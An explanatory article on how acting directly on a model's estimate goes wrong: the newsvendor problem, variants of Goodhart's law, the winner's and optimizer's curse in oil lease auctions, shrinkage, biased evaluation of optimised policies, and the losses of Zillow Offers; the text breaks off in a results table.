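# When a model's estimate becomes the decision: Goodhart-style failures in pricing and other automated systems

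## Why an estimate is not yet a decision, and what Goodhart's law adds

Organisations use statistical models to estimate things they cannot observe before they have to act, such as what a house will sell for, how likely a borrower is to default, or how many days a patient will need in hospital. At first, somebody usually weighs the estimate along with whatever else they know. Later, often to save time or to treat like cases alike, the organisation may act on the estimate alone, so that the estimated price becomes the offer. This can go badly even when the model is accurate on average. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have several explanations, the best known of which is Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

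An estimate is a model's output about an unknown quantity. A decision rule is a procedure that turns estimates and any other information into an action. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, as exam marks do for learning. Offering whatever the model estimates is also a decision rule, but a very crude one, as a simple example shows.

### A bakery with a perfect forecast

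Suppose a bakery's customers want 100 loaves a day on average. Demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 20, and the baker's forecast matches this distribution exactly. Each customer who leaves without a loaf costs the bakery 3, and each loaf unsold at the end of the day costs 1. How many loaves should the baker make?

The baker should bake more than 100 loaves. The 101st loaf sells on about half of all days. Baking it saves 3 on those days and wastes 1 on the others, for an average gain of about 1 a day. Each additional loaf adds less because it sells on fewer days. The baker should stop at the loaf that sells on one day in four, because there the expected saving (a quarter of 3) equals the expected waste (three quarters of 1). That means baking enough to cover demand on 75% of days. The 75th percentile of a normal distribution is 0.674 standard deviations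 above the mean, so the best number to bake is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must choose in the morning how many papers to stock. Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem*, give the general rule. If p is the cost of each unit of unmet demand and h the cost of each unit left over, the best order Q satisfies

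F(Q) = Pr(demand ≤ Q) = p / (p + h),

which for the bakery is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Baking 100 loaves costs an average of 31.9 a day in waste and missed sales. Baking 113 costs 25.4. The baker who takes the forecast as the order therefore pays about a quarter more than necessary, and a better estimate of average demand would not help, since that estimate has no error in it. What the number 100 leaves out is the spread of demand and the two costs. Swap the costs and the best order drops to about 87, on the same forecast. The estimate and the best action coincide only if the costs happen to be equal, or if the baker somehow knows each day's demand in advance.

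Yes-or-no decisions work the same way, with a cut-off in place of an order. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of medical scoring tools, describes cut-offs on a predicted risk that balance likely benefit against likely harm. If missing an illness does three times as much harm as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness exceeds one quarter, even if the patient is more likely to be healthy than ill.

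People find this hard to do by feel. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) reviews a line of experiments, begun by Schweitzer and Cachon in 2000, in which participants order too little when missed sales cost more than waste and too much when waste costs more. One explanation is that they anchor on average demand and adjust too little. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in three language models that newer ones have since surpassed. GPT-4's orders were up to 70% further from the best order than the human benchmarks, though GPT-4o came close to the best order. Someone given a forecast and told to use good judgement may therefore order not far from 100, so it is safer to write the decision rule down.

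### What Goodhart said, and what Strathern made of it

Goodhart's law is about cases where acting on a statistical relationship damages it. The bakery is not such a case, because the baker's misuse of the forecast doesn't affect the forecast itself.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he explains that each country tended to target the measure of money that had until then shown the most stable relationship with national income. The Bank's economists had some confidence in equations describing such relationships. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes a colleague's verdict that the equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy", then re-examines them against more recent experience.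 By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. McIntyre (2000), quoting a reference book, gives the usual reason, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. When the authorities restrict one kind of money, business moves to a kind they are not counting.

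At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He intended the remark as a joke, and he says it rested on limited observation and no deeper theory. A later version in his book *Monetary Theory and Practice* omits the words "tend to". In that version, which the biographical page *Charles Goodhart* reproduces, such a regularity "will collapse" when a government tries to rely on it for control.

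The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

Goodhart was describing an authority that relies on a relationship between two quantities, while Strathern was describing people who are subject to a single measure and now have a target to hit. Strathern's wording hardly applies to a company that sets its prices from a model, because the company has given nobody a target and its customers may not know that the model exists. Goodhart's wording does apply, because the company is using a past regularity for control. Strathern's sentence is also more absolute,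 since it doesn't allow for the many measures that get somewhat worse but stay useful.

Her version is closer in spirit to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) writes that Campbell was concerned with how participants exploit a metric, and Goodhart with how inferences about a system fail after its rules change.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

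As a slogan, Goodhart's law covers both monetary policy and degree classes, which makes it too loose to diagnose anything. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more strictly, as what occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic set-up, a decision maker wants a high value of a goal G, can see only a proxy M, and keeps whatever scores above a cut-off on M. They distinguish four ways this can fail.

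The simplest form is regressional. Suppose a score M equals the true value G plus random noise. Anything with a very high score probably has a high G and probably also a lucky error, so its true value will tend to be lower than its score. If true value and error vary by the same amount and both are normally distributed, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better than average. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height and ability are correlated but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people. This effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure. A buyer who automatically takes the ten lots that a model rates as most underpriced, for example, ends up with some real bargains and some of the model's worst mistakes.

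Usually that only makes selection less rewarding than it appears, but the effect can be worse. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), when errors are heavy-tailed relative to the goal, huge errors are rare but still common enough to dominate the top of the ranking. Selecting more strictly by the proxy then either gains nothing, which the paper calls weak Goodhart, or makes results on the goal worse, which it calls strong Goodhart.

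Extremal effects arise when a relationship holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. The model may be a simplification, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In pricing, this happens if a model is fitted only to prices between 2 and 4, and the shop charges 9 because the model predicts the highest profit there.

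In the causal kind, the decision maker's own intervention breaks the link. A developer can use wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but enough windmills in one place will change the wind. A hotel's occupancy and prices both peak in August, so a model built on its records will estimate more bookings at a higher price. If the hotel raises its January price on that basis, it will have empty rooms. The bakery could also spoil its own data this way. On days when it sells out, sales are only a proxy for demand, because the baker never learns how many more customers came, a difficulty that Rossi and colleagues also deal with. A baker who makes 100 loaves every day will record average sales of about 92. If the baker then makes only 92 a day, average sales will fall again, and an order based on them will be lower still.

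Adversarial effects arise only when someone else, with different goals, acts on the proxy. When a lender's estimate is the decision, for example, loan applicants may find out which answers raise their score and supply them. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Hennessy and Goodhart, who proposed the law nearly fifty years earlier, work through the mathematics. Suppose a lender fits a scoring formula to honest past data and publishes it. One item on the form raises the score by β per unit, and overstating that item by an amount a burdens the applicant with effort or risk equal to ca²/2. The overstatement adds βa to the score, so the applicant's best choice is a = β/c, and the score comes out too high by β²/c.

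Hennessy and Goodhart call this excess Goodhart bias. It grows with the square of β, so the most informative items on the form are also the ones most worth faking. If everyone faces the same known costs of manipulation, the lender can subtract the bias from every score and predict as well as before. Applicants still pad their forms because anyone who stopped would score below the truth, so they all bear the cost and none benefits. In a related model by Frankel and Kartik, the statistician cannot eliminate the bias because people differ in how easily they can manipulate.

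How much harm this does varies from case to case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal in past data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal, so a proxy needs testing under the selection it will guide. It adds that some proxies survive such selection, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance. These points apply well outside the paper's subject.

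### Three failures that people run together

A decision that starts with a model's estimate can go wrong in at least three ways, which need different fixes. People often blame Goodhart's law for all of them.

An estimate can leave out the costs of error, as the bakery's forecast did. This is not a Goodhart effect in the strict sense, because average demand stays at 100 when the baker acts on the forecast, and no relationship collapses. A decision rule that includes those costs fixes the problem.

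Choosing the option with the best estimate can mean choosing one whose estimate is too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and oil companies encountered it when they bid for drilling rights. It fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a regressional Goodhart effect, though it seems a borderline case. The model remains as accurate as before across all cases, and results fall short of the estimates only among the chosen ones. Accounting for the costs of error will not fix this. The decision maker has to discount the most attractive estimates before comparing them.

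Other people can respond to the rule. Applicants may change their answers, or the sellers who accept a company's offers may be mostly those who know the offer is too high (adverse selection). These are Goodhart effects in the full sense, because the relationship in the historical data no longer holds for the cases the organisation now gets. More data from before the rule existed will not reveal the problem. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome being predicted, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a predicted date for leaving a nursing home can change when a resident leaves if payment stops on that date.

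One system can have all these problems at once, which is probably why people confuse them. A lender could set its cut-off without considering what a default costs, lend most to the applicants whose scores benefited most from chance errors, and teach next year's applicants what to write to get approved.

### Input, default or action

The harm also depends on how the model's output becomes an action. A person may consider the estimate along with other inputs before deciding. The estimate may be a default that takes effect unless somebody changes it. Or it may take effect automatically, before anyone can stop it. A system has a human in the loop if a person can examine, change or refuse the output before it takes effect. A decision to depart from the output is called an override.

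Medicine has a similar distinction. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* follows Reilly and Evans in separating assistive tools, which give a clinician only a probability, from directive tools, which also recommend a test or treatment. A directive tool is close to a default, though the clinician still has to carry out the recommendation.

A predicted risk may help patients more when it comes with a treatment recommendation, even though the risk alone leaves physicians more room for judgement. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, tried both approaches with a model that predicts the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. They first ran a randomised trial with 79 physicians and more than 12,000 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Physicians who saw each patient's risk on screen gave more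 preventive drugs than their colleagues, but their patients were sick just as often. The researchers then added a treatment recommendation, based largely on existing guidelines, and patients did better after the change than before it.

The second study was not randomised, and 34 of its 42 attending physicians had taken part in the first and received its results, which may explain some of the improvement. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation was the likely cause, because both prescribing and outcomes changed in line with each patient's predicted risk. If so, the physicians in the first trial were much like a baker who has a forecast but no rule for turning it into an order. The recommendation in the second study supplied that rule, and physicians remained free to depart from it. But if staff never change a default in practice, it has the same effect as an automatic decision,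 even if it is officially only a recommendation.

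## Oil lease auctions: bidding what the geologists estimated

Governments often sell the right to drill for oil by sealed bid. Nobody knows how much oil a tract of land or seabed holds until someone drills, so each company has its experts estimate what the tract is worth and bases its bid on their figure. In 1971 three engineers at the American oil company Atlantic Richfield argued that a company bidding this way was likely to lose money, even if its estimates were right on average.

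The engineers, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, wanted to explain poor returns on offshore leases. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) quotes their remark that since 1950 the Gulf of Mexico had paid off at "something less than the local credit union". They argued that a company tends to win the tracts its experts overestimated and lose the ones they underestimated, so errors that may cancel out across all the tracts the experts studied don't cancel out across the ones the company wins.

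Economists call this the winner's curse. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth or, in milder cases, make a smaller profit than it expected.

### How the loss grows with the number of bidders

Suppose a tract is worth $100 million to whichever company gets it. Each company's estimate is unbiased, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20 million. Every company bids what its experts estimate. The company with the highest estimate wins and overpays by the amount that estimate exceeds $100 million.

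Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are bidders. That maximum is 1.03 for four draws and 1.54 for ten. With four bidders, the highest estimate therefore averages about $121 million, and the winner loses about $21 million. With ten, the average rises to about $131 million and the loss to about $31 million.

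The experts are equally good in both auctions, but extra bidders make it more likely that someone has made a big mistake. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill." In this example, that bidder would have overpaid by about $45 million.

Companies usually bid less than their estimates, which helps. But if they all subtract the same amount, the company with the highest estimate still wins. To break even, they would have to subtract $21 million with four bidders and $31 million with ten. A single company can't solve the problem with better geology while its rivals keep bidding their raw estimates. Arbuzov calculates that if one of ten bidders knows the exact value and bids it, that company wins only when the other nine all estimate too low, which happens in about one auction in 500.

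### What happened in Alaska and the Gulf

On September 10, 1969, Alaska held its first sale of North Slope leases after the Prudhoe Bay oil discovery. Petroleum News reports that the sale brought the state more than $900 million. The second-highest bids totaled only $370 million, according to figures Thaler takes from the three engineers. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay* adds that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four-fifths of their leases.

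These figures suggest that the companies disagreed far more than the ones in the example above. The winners didn't necessarily overpay, because a tract can be a bargain even at four times the next bid. Whether they did depends on what the leases went on to earn.

Thaler describes two studies of leases sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen found that 62% of 1,223 leases were dry and 22% made a profit. The average lease lost about $192,000 in present value, even though oil prices rose more than tenfold in the 1970s. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate and other assumptions, and concluded that the companies would have made money even at constant prices. But they also calculated what each of 18 frequent bidders would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by the same number while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would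 have earned more by bidding less, and the median best multiplier was 0.68. So it is unclear whether the industry as a whole lost money, but many companies seem to have bid too much.

Some companies adjusted their bids. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding*, a study of offshore sales, found that companies bid less when more rivals were after the same highly uncertain tract, which is the right direction to adjust. It found no such pattern in a sale where companies already had experience with closely related tracts. Capen told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that his team used its own bidding model for 35 years and changed only the method of calculation, once.

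### Jars of coins

The winner's curse is easier to measure when the researcher knows what the prize is worth. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran 48 auctions with 419 MBA students, who bid on jars of coins and batches of paper clips without knowing that each was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, which should have made overpaying less likely, but the winning bid averaged $10.01, for a loss of $2.01. In 22 of the 48 auctions, however, the typical winning bid was below $8.

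Bazerman and Samuelson also told the students how many people were bidding, which ranged from 4 to 26. The students' bids barely changed with the number of bidders, even though the winner is more likely to have overestimated when more people bid.

Practice doesn't reliably fix this. Thaler describes experiments by John Kagel and colleagues in which people bid repeatedly and saw their results. Groups of three to five bidders made money, but groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, when theoretically ideal bidding would have earned them $4.68. In a related experiment, managers from construction firms did no better than students, even though such firms regularly bid for contracts. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but not in the laboratory. An organisation that replaces such people with a model may lose those rules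 of thumb unless somebody writes them into the decision rule.

### The same disappointment without rivals

A company can overpay in much the same way when nobody bids against it. Suppose it can buy one of three tracts at a fixed price and picks the one with the highest estimate. If each tract is worth $100 million and the estimates are as noisy as before, the highest estimate averages $117 million, so the company gets a tract worth $17 million less than it expected, on average.

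James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The expected overestimate grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options, which would be $40 million in the tract example.

The proof assumes only that every estimate is unbiased. Let P (for "picked") be the option with the highest estimate, and B the option that is really best. They may be the same option, but the company can't tell.

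1. P is worth no more than B, because B is the best option.
2. B's estimate is equal to its true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased.
3. P's estimate is at least as high as B's, because the company picked the highest estimate.

Writing V for true value, X for estimate and E for an average over the possible errors, this gives

E[V of P] ≤ V of B = E[X of B] ≤ E[X of P].

On average, then, the picked option is worth no more than its estimate, and it is worth less unless the company is certain to pick the best option. This holds even if the errors aren't normal or independent. Picking the option with the highest estimate may well be the best choice available, but the company shouldn't expect to get the full estimated value.

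The curse is weaker when the options are clearly different. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options with evenly spaced true values. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures, published after a consultant found an error in the simulation. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time. The average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when the options are identical. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse fades much more slowly than first reported. It nearly disappears once the gap reaches three standard deviations.

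### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy Smith and Winkler proposed is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker already knew about options of that kind. Suppose the true values of tracts in a region have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, while the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal distributions, the expected value of a tract with estimate X is

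m + λ(X − m), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This is called shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the average. The noisier the estimate, the smaller λ is and the stronger the pull.

Suppose tracts in the region are worth $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $15 million, and the estimates have a standard error of $20 million. Then λ is 225 / (225 + 400), or 0.36. A tract that the experts estimate at $140 million has an expected value of 100 + 0.36 × 40, or $114.4 million. At a price of $120 million, the raw estimate implies a profit of $20 million, but the company should turn the tract down.

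Shrinkage can also change which option looks best. Suppose the experts estimate that a second tract is worth only $125 million, but they have much better data on it, so the standard error is $5 million. Then λ is 0.9 and the expected value is $122.5 million, which makes the second tract the better buy.

Shrinking equally noisy estimates changes the values the company expects but not their ranking. When the company picks the highest of ten estimates, each with a standard error of $20 million, the raw estimate of its pick averages $138 million, while the pick's true value and shrunken estimate both average $114 million.

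The company can often work out the prior average and spread from its own records. If its errors are unrelated to the true values, the variance of its estimates across many tracts should be τ² + σ². Estimates with a standard deviation of $25 million and a standard error of $20 million imply that τ² is 625 − 400 = 225, so τ is the $15 million used above. Smith and Winkler used a more elaborate version, called a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions a 2007 paper that also used hierarchical models on much the same problem but was cited only three times in 20 years.

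The accuracy of the result depends on the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that if the decision maker assumes too wide a spread of true values, shrinkage removes only part of the bias. With an assumed spread of $30 million instead of $15 million, the tract estimated at $140 million would still be valued at $128 million.

### Why a bidder has to go further

Shrinkage is enough when a company chooses alone, because it has already seen every estimate that affects its choice. Once it has used those estimates to calculate each tract's expected value, it learns nothing more about the tracts by picking one.

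In an auction, the outcome also depends on the other bidders' estimates, which the company hasn't seen. Holt and Sherman point out that winning tends to mean those estimates were relatively low. Before bidding, a company therefore has to estimate what the tract would be worth if its bid turned out to be the highest.

The tract with an estimate of $140 million has a shrunken value of $114.4 million. If the rivals' estimates are just as noisy and the highest estimate wins, the tract's expected value to the winner falls to about $110.5 million when the company beats three rivals, and to about $106 million when it beats nine. To expect a profit, the company has to bid less than the tract's expected value in each case.

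More rivals also give a company a reason to bid higher, since a low bid is less likely to win. In Kagel's first-price auctions, the ideal strategy was still to bid more cautiously as the group grew, but participants bid more aggressively. A similar problem arises without rival bidders when the seller knows more than the buyer, because the seller's acceptance then reveals information too.

### Decision rules learned from data

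An organisation that acts on a model's estimates may make thousands of choices a day. Researchers call a rule that assigns an action to each person or case a "policy". In refugee resettlement, for example, a model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each of several dozen places, and an algorithm then assigns people to places to maximise total predicted employment within each place's capacity.

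The algorithm favours assignments for which the model overestimates employment. If we estimate the benefit the easy way, by comparing the model's total predictions for the new assignments with past employment, we count those errors as gains.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers, all from a leading management journal, that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the result, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

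To see how large the error could be, they created artificial refugee data in which a person's chance of finding work depended half on the person and half on the place, with no benefit from matching particular people to particular places. Once every place was full, total expected employment was the same however the algorithm distributed people. The model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies of refugee matching had reported.

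Choosing a policy with one model and evaluating it with another, trained on separate data, works if the only problem is random noise, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail when both models are wrong in the same way. In one of their examples, an outcome rises steadily as a setting increases from 0, then collapses to zero at the top of the range. Suppose the outcome peaks at 100 when the setting is 0.99 and is zero at 1. A straight line fitted to evenly spread data is never off by more than about 1.5 at settings up to 0.99. But its highest prediction, 99.5, is at a setting of 1, where the true outcome is zero. A second line fitted to new data will make the same mistake.

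Methods that prevent overfitting can also cause errors. In another example, nearly all past refugees went to town B and hardly any to town A. Education affects work prospects equally in both towns, but there is too little data from A to show this. A standard penalty on large coefficients makes the model treat part of education's effect as general and part as specific to B. The model then underestimates how much a lack of education hurts work prospects in A, so sending less educated people there looks like an improvement.

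This penalty is itself a form of shrinkage, but its failure doesn't contradict the previous advice. Shrinkage is right on average only if the prior describes the world reasonably well, and here the penalty favours an effect that doesn't exist. Bastani and colleagues argue that this kind of error is easy to miss when there is enough data to make a model look accurate overall but too little to check the unusual cases that the optimiser picks.

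The simulation doesn't show that refugee matching fails in reality. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-examined records from a large American resettlement agency, including the data behind their original 2018 study. Past assignments were close to random, so some refugees had by chance gone where the algorithm would have sent them. The researchers used those refugees' actual employment, giving more weight to those whose placement had been less likely. This method, inverse probability weighting, needs no predictive model of employment.

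In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and the weighting method gave 14.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. On newer data, the model predicted 8.4 points and the weighting method gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Versions that combined the two methods or grouped small locations mostly found statistically significant gains. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their original result, possibly because their models understated the differences between places. Their evidence makes a benefit likely, but the intervals are too wide to establish its size.

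Those wide intervals are the main drawback of checking a policy against actual outcomes. If 1,000 refugees had gone at random to 43 places of equal size, only about 23 would have gone to the place the algorithm chose for them. An employment rate based on 23 people has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Bansak and colleagues reduced this problem by combining the smallest locations into one. They also used a method that starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the errors observed among the matching cases.

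Another approach is to calculate the bias and subtract it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a correction that accounts for how estimation errors affect the chosen decision. In an investment example with 40 portfolio weights and 100 observations, the uncorrected calculation overstated the portfolios' performance, while five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a fifth of the data for testing, understated it. The corrected estimate came close to the true results without solving the problem again for each split of the data. Bastani and colleagues caution that such corrections generally need the underlying predictions to be unbiased, which is hard to guarantee when a policy treats each person differently.

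Correcting the evaluation of a bad policy doesn't improve the policy, so *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) changes how the policy is chosen. Its algorithm considers both the expected gain and the chance that the gain will pass a significance test on held-back data. The policy most likely to pass makes small changes to existing practice, mainly where the expected benefit is large and outcomes vary little. It also assigns people to options at random, with set probabilities, so similar people don't always get the same one. Moving further from existing practice can raise the expected gain but leaves fewer past cases to test the policy on, so the organisation has to decide how much expected gain to give up for a better chance of confirming a gain. The researchers have so far tested the method in simulations.

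## Zillow Offers: buying houses at a price set by an algorithm

The American property website Zillow bought houses for cash from 2018 to 2021, using an algorithm to help set its offers. An oil company that wins an auction learns too late that its rivals valued the tract less. Zillow may have had no rival bidder for a house, but the seller had lived in it and knew its faults. Zillow stopped buying houses after losing hundreds of millions of dollars in a single quarter.

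The algorithm produces the Zestimate, an estimate of market value that Zillow publishes for more than 100 million American homes. At first it was just information for owners and house-hunters, and Zillow earned most of its money from advertising and referral fees. In April 2018 Zillow also became an "iBuyer", or instant buyer, through a service called Zillow Offers. An iBuyer makes a quick cash offer, buys the house, makes some repairs and puts it back on the market, which saves the seller months of waiting for a buyer. Two competitors, Opendoor and Offerpad, had started a few years earlier.

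### How Zillow made an offer

Many of the details come from a lawsuit by Zillow's shareholders. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised their complaint, which relied partly on former employees. The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it had to treat the complaint's factual claims as true, and no trial has tested them since.

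According to the complaint, an offer originally took four steps:

1. The owner looked up the home's Zestimate and asked Zillow for an offer.
2. Zillow sent out a pricing expert, who adjusted the Zestimate and recommended a figure.
3. Computer models estimated how long the home would take to resell and how its value would change in the meantime.
4. Zillow settled on an estimated value and made an initial offer.

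The Zestimate was therefore one input among several. On February 25, 2021, Zillow announced that in certain markets the Zestimate would serve as its initial cash offer. Zillow said in the press release that this "demonstrates the confidence we have in the Zestimate". According to the complaint, the change also removed the pricing expert from the process.

On June 15 Zillow announced an upgrade that let the Zestimate react faster to market trends. The investors say the company had already missed its targets for buying homes and had concluded that its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. Public remarks by Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, fit the claim about the models. He told an investment conference in September that Zillow aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home, but had made nearly 6% in the second quarter, largely because prices had risen. A profit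 that far above the plan suggests Zillow could have offered more and bought more homes.

The investors allege that Zillow then began "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its competitors, and that managers added "overlays", percentage increases to the prices that the algorithm and the pricing analysts had indicated. According to the complaint, the increases averaged 4% to 8% across all markets from about the start of June until August. On a $400,000 home, that is an extra $16,000 to $32,000. A later order in the same case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024), describes increases of up to 7%. It also recounts the allegation that purchases more than doubled in one quarter after the overlays began, while Zillow told shareholders that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand.

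If the allegations are right, people stopped adjusting offers for individual houses and instead raised offers across the board. A pricing expert who notices a cracked wall can lower the offer for only that house. An overlay raises the offers for sound and faulty houses by the same percentage, so it can correct a model that is too low everywhere but can't account for differences between houses that the model missed.

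### The losses and the lawsuit

On October 18, 2021, Zillow announced that it would sign no new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow Group (2021) reported that Zillow Offers had brought in $1.17 billion in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The division that ran it lost $422 million before tax. The loss included a $304 million write-down on homes that Zillow had bought during the quarter for more than it expected to sell them for. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet finished buying.

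The District Court's 2024 order, again drawing on the complaint, says Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes. It also mentions a plan to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. If the losses came to $569 million, the top of Zillow's range, the average loss across the 18,000 homes was about $32,000, or 8% of that $400,000 average price.

Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued that month over what executives had told investors, since overpaying for houses is not in itself illegal. In December 2022 a judge let most of the claims proceed. The court later allowed the shareholders to sue as a class, and an appeals court upheld that decision. In early October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal.

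A little over three weeks later, on October 28, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that insurance would cover about $48 million of it and that Zillow admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement still needed a judge's approval, and the shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), said it would ask the court for preliminary approval.

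### How a fair offer attracts the wrong houses

A company can lose money on houses even if its estimates are right on average and it offers no more than those estimates. Suppose 100 owners ask for an offer. Their houses look identical in the data, and the algorithm values each at $300,000. 80 are sound and worth $310,000, while 20 have a fault such as damp and are worth $260,000, so the average is $300,000. Each owner knows which kind they have. Half the owners in each group are in a hurry and would accept $25,000 less than their house is worth to sell at once. The rest would rather wait for the full value.

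If the company offers $300,000, all 20 owners of faulty houses accept, because no informed buyer would pay them that much. The 40 owners of sound houses who are in a hurry also accept, and the other 40 refuse. The company buys 60 houses, a third of them faulty. These 60 houses are worth $293,300 on average, so the company loses an average of about $6,700 per house.

This is adverse selection, and it makes a seller's acceptance bad news about the house.

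The company can fix this by offering less, up to a point. At $285,000 the same 60 owners accept, and the company gains about $8,300 per house. At $284,000, however, every owner of a sound house refuses, so the company buys only the 20 faulty houses and loses $24,000 on each.

Now suppose the market speeds up and houses sell within days. Owners in a hurry might give up only $5,000 for an instant sale, so those with sound houses want at least $305,000. If the company pays that, it loses about $11,700 per house. If it offers less, it gets only faulty houses, so to avoid a loss it has to offer no more than $260,000, and it will then buy very few houses.

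A better estimate of the average value wouldn't help in either market. The company needs to tell sound houses from faulty ones, which usually means sending somebody to inspect them, and that takes time.

A higher offer improves the mix of houses the company buys. At $310,000, all 100 owners accept, and only a fifth of the houses are faulty. But the company pays $10,000 too much on average and buys more houses, so its total loss rises from about $400,000 at the $300,000 offer to $1 million. Raising the offer therefore reduces adverse selection but worsens the separate problem of overpaying.

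### What iBuyers bought in calmer years

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studies iBuyer activity from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. Its records include about 6,000 iBuyer purchases.

The companies paid about 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, or about $9,000 on an average house, as the example suggests they should. They resold for about 1.6% more than other sellers got. The gap between purchase and sale price was around 5%, and they also charged sellers a fee slightly higher than a normal agent's commission. The gap and the fee had to cover repairs, staff, finance and property taxes.

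They also avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to value from recorded characteristics, and among the houses they did buy, they earned least on those that were harder to value. They avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months too, so they mostly served owners who could have sold fairly easily without them.

Characteristics such as size, age and build quality, together with location and date, explained more than 80% of the variation in iBuyers' prices, compared with 68% for other buyers'. Buchak and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary buyers consider things an algorithm can't easily capture, like the view or a neighbour's neglected garden. Some of the difference may arise because iBuyers preferred fairly new, standard houses, but an owner still probably knows things about a house that aren't in the database.

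### Why a fast market is dangerous

To measure how much this matters, the researchers built a mathematical model of a housing market in which about 11% of houses have a fault known only to the owner. An owner can list the house and typically wait about 90 days for a sale, or sell to an iBuyer, which completes the purchase in 15. The iBuyer gets an imperfect signal of whether the house is good or bad, and sets a price for each signal. The researchers chose the remaining settings to match data from 2018, when iBuyers handled roughly 5% of sales in these markets. They then changed conditions in the model and recalculated the iBuyers' share of sales.

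| Change to the model | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None | About 5% |
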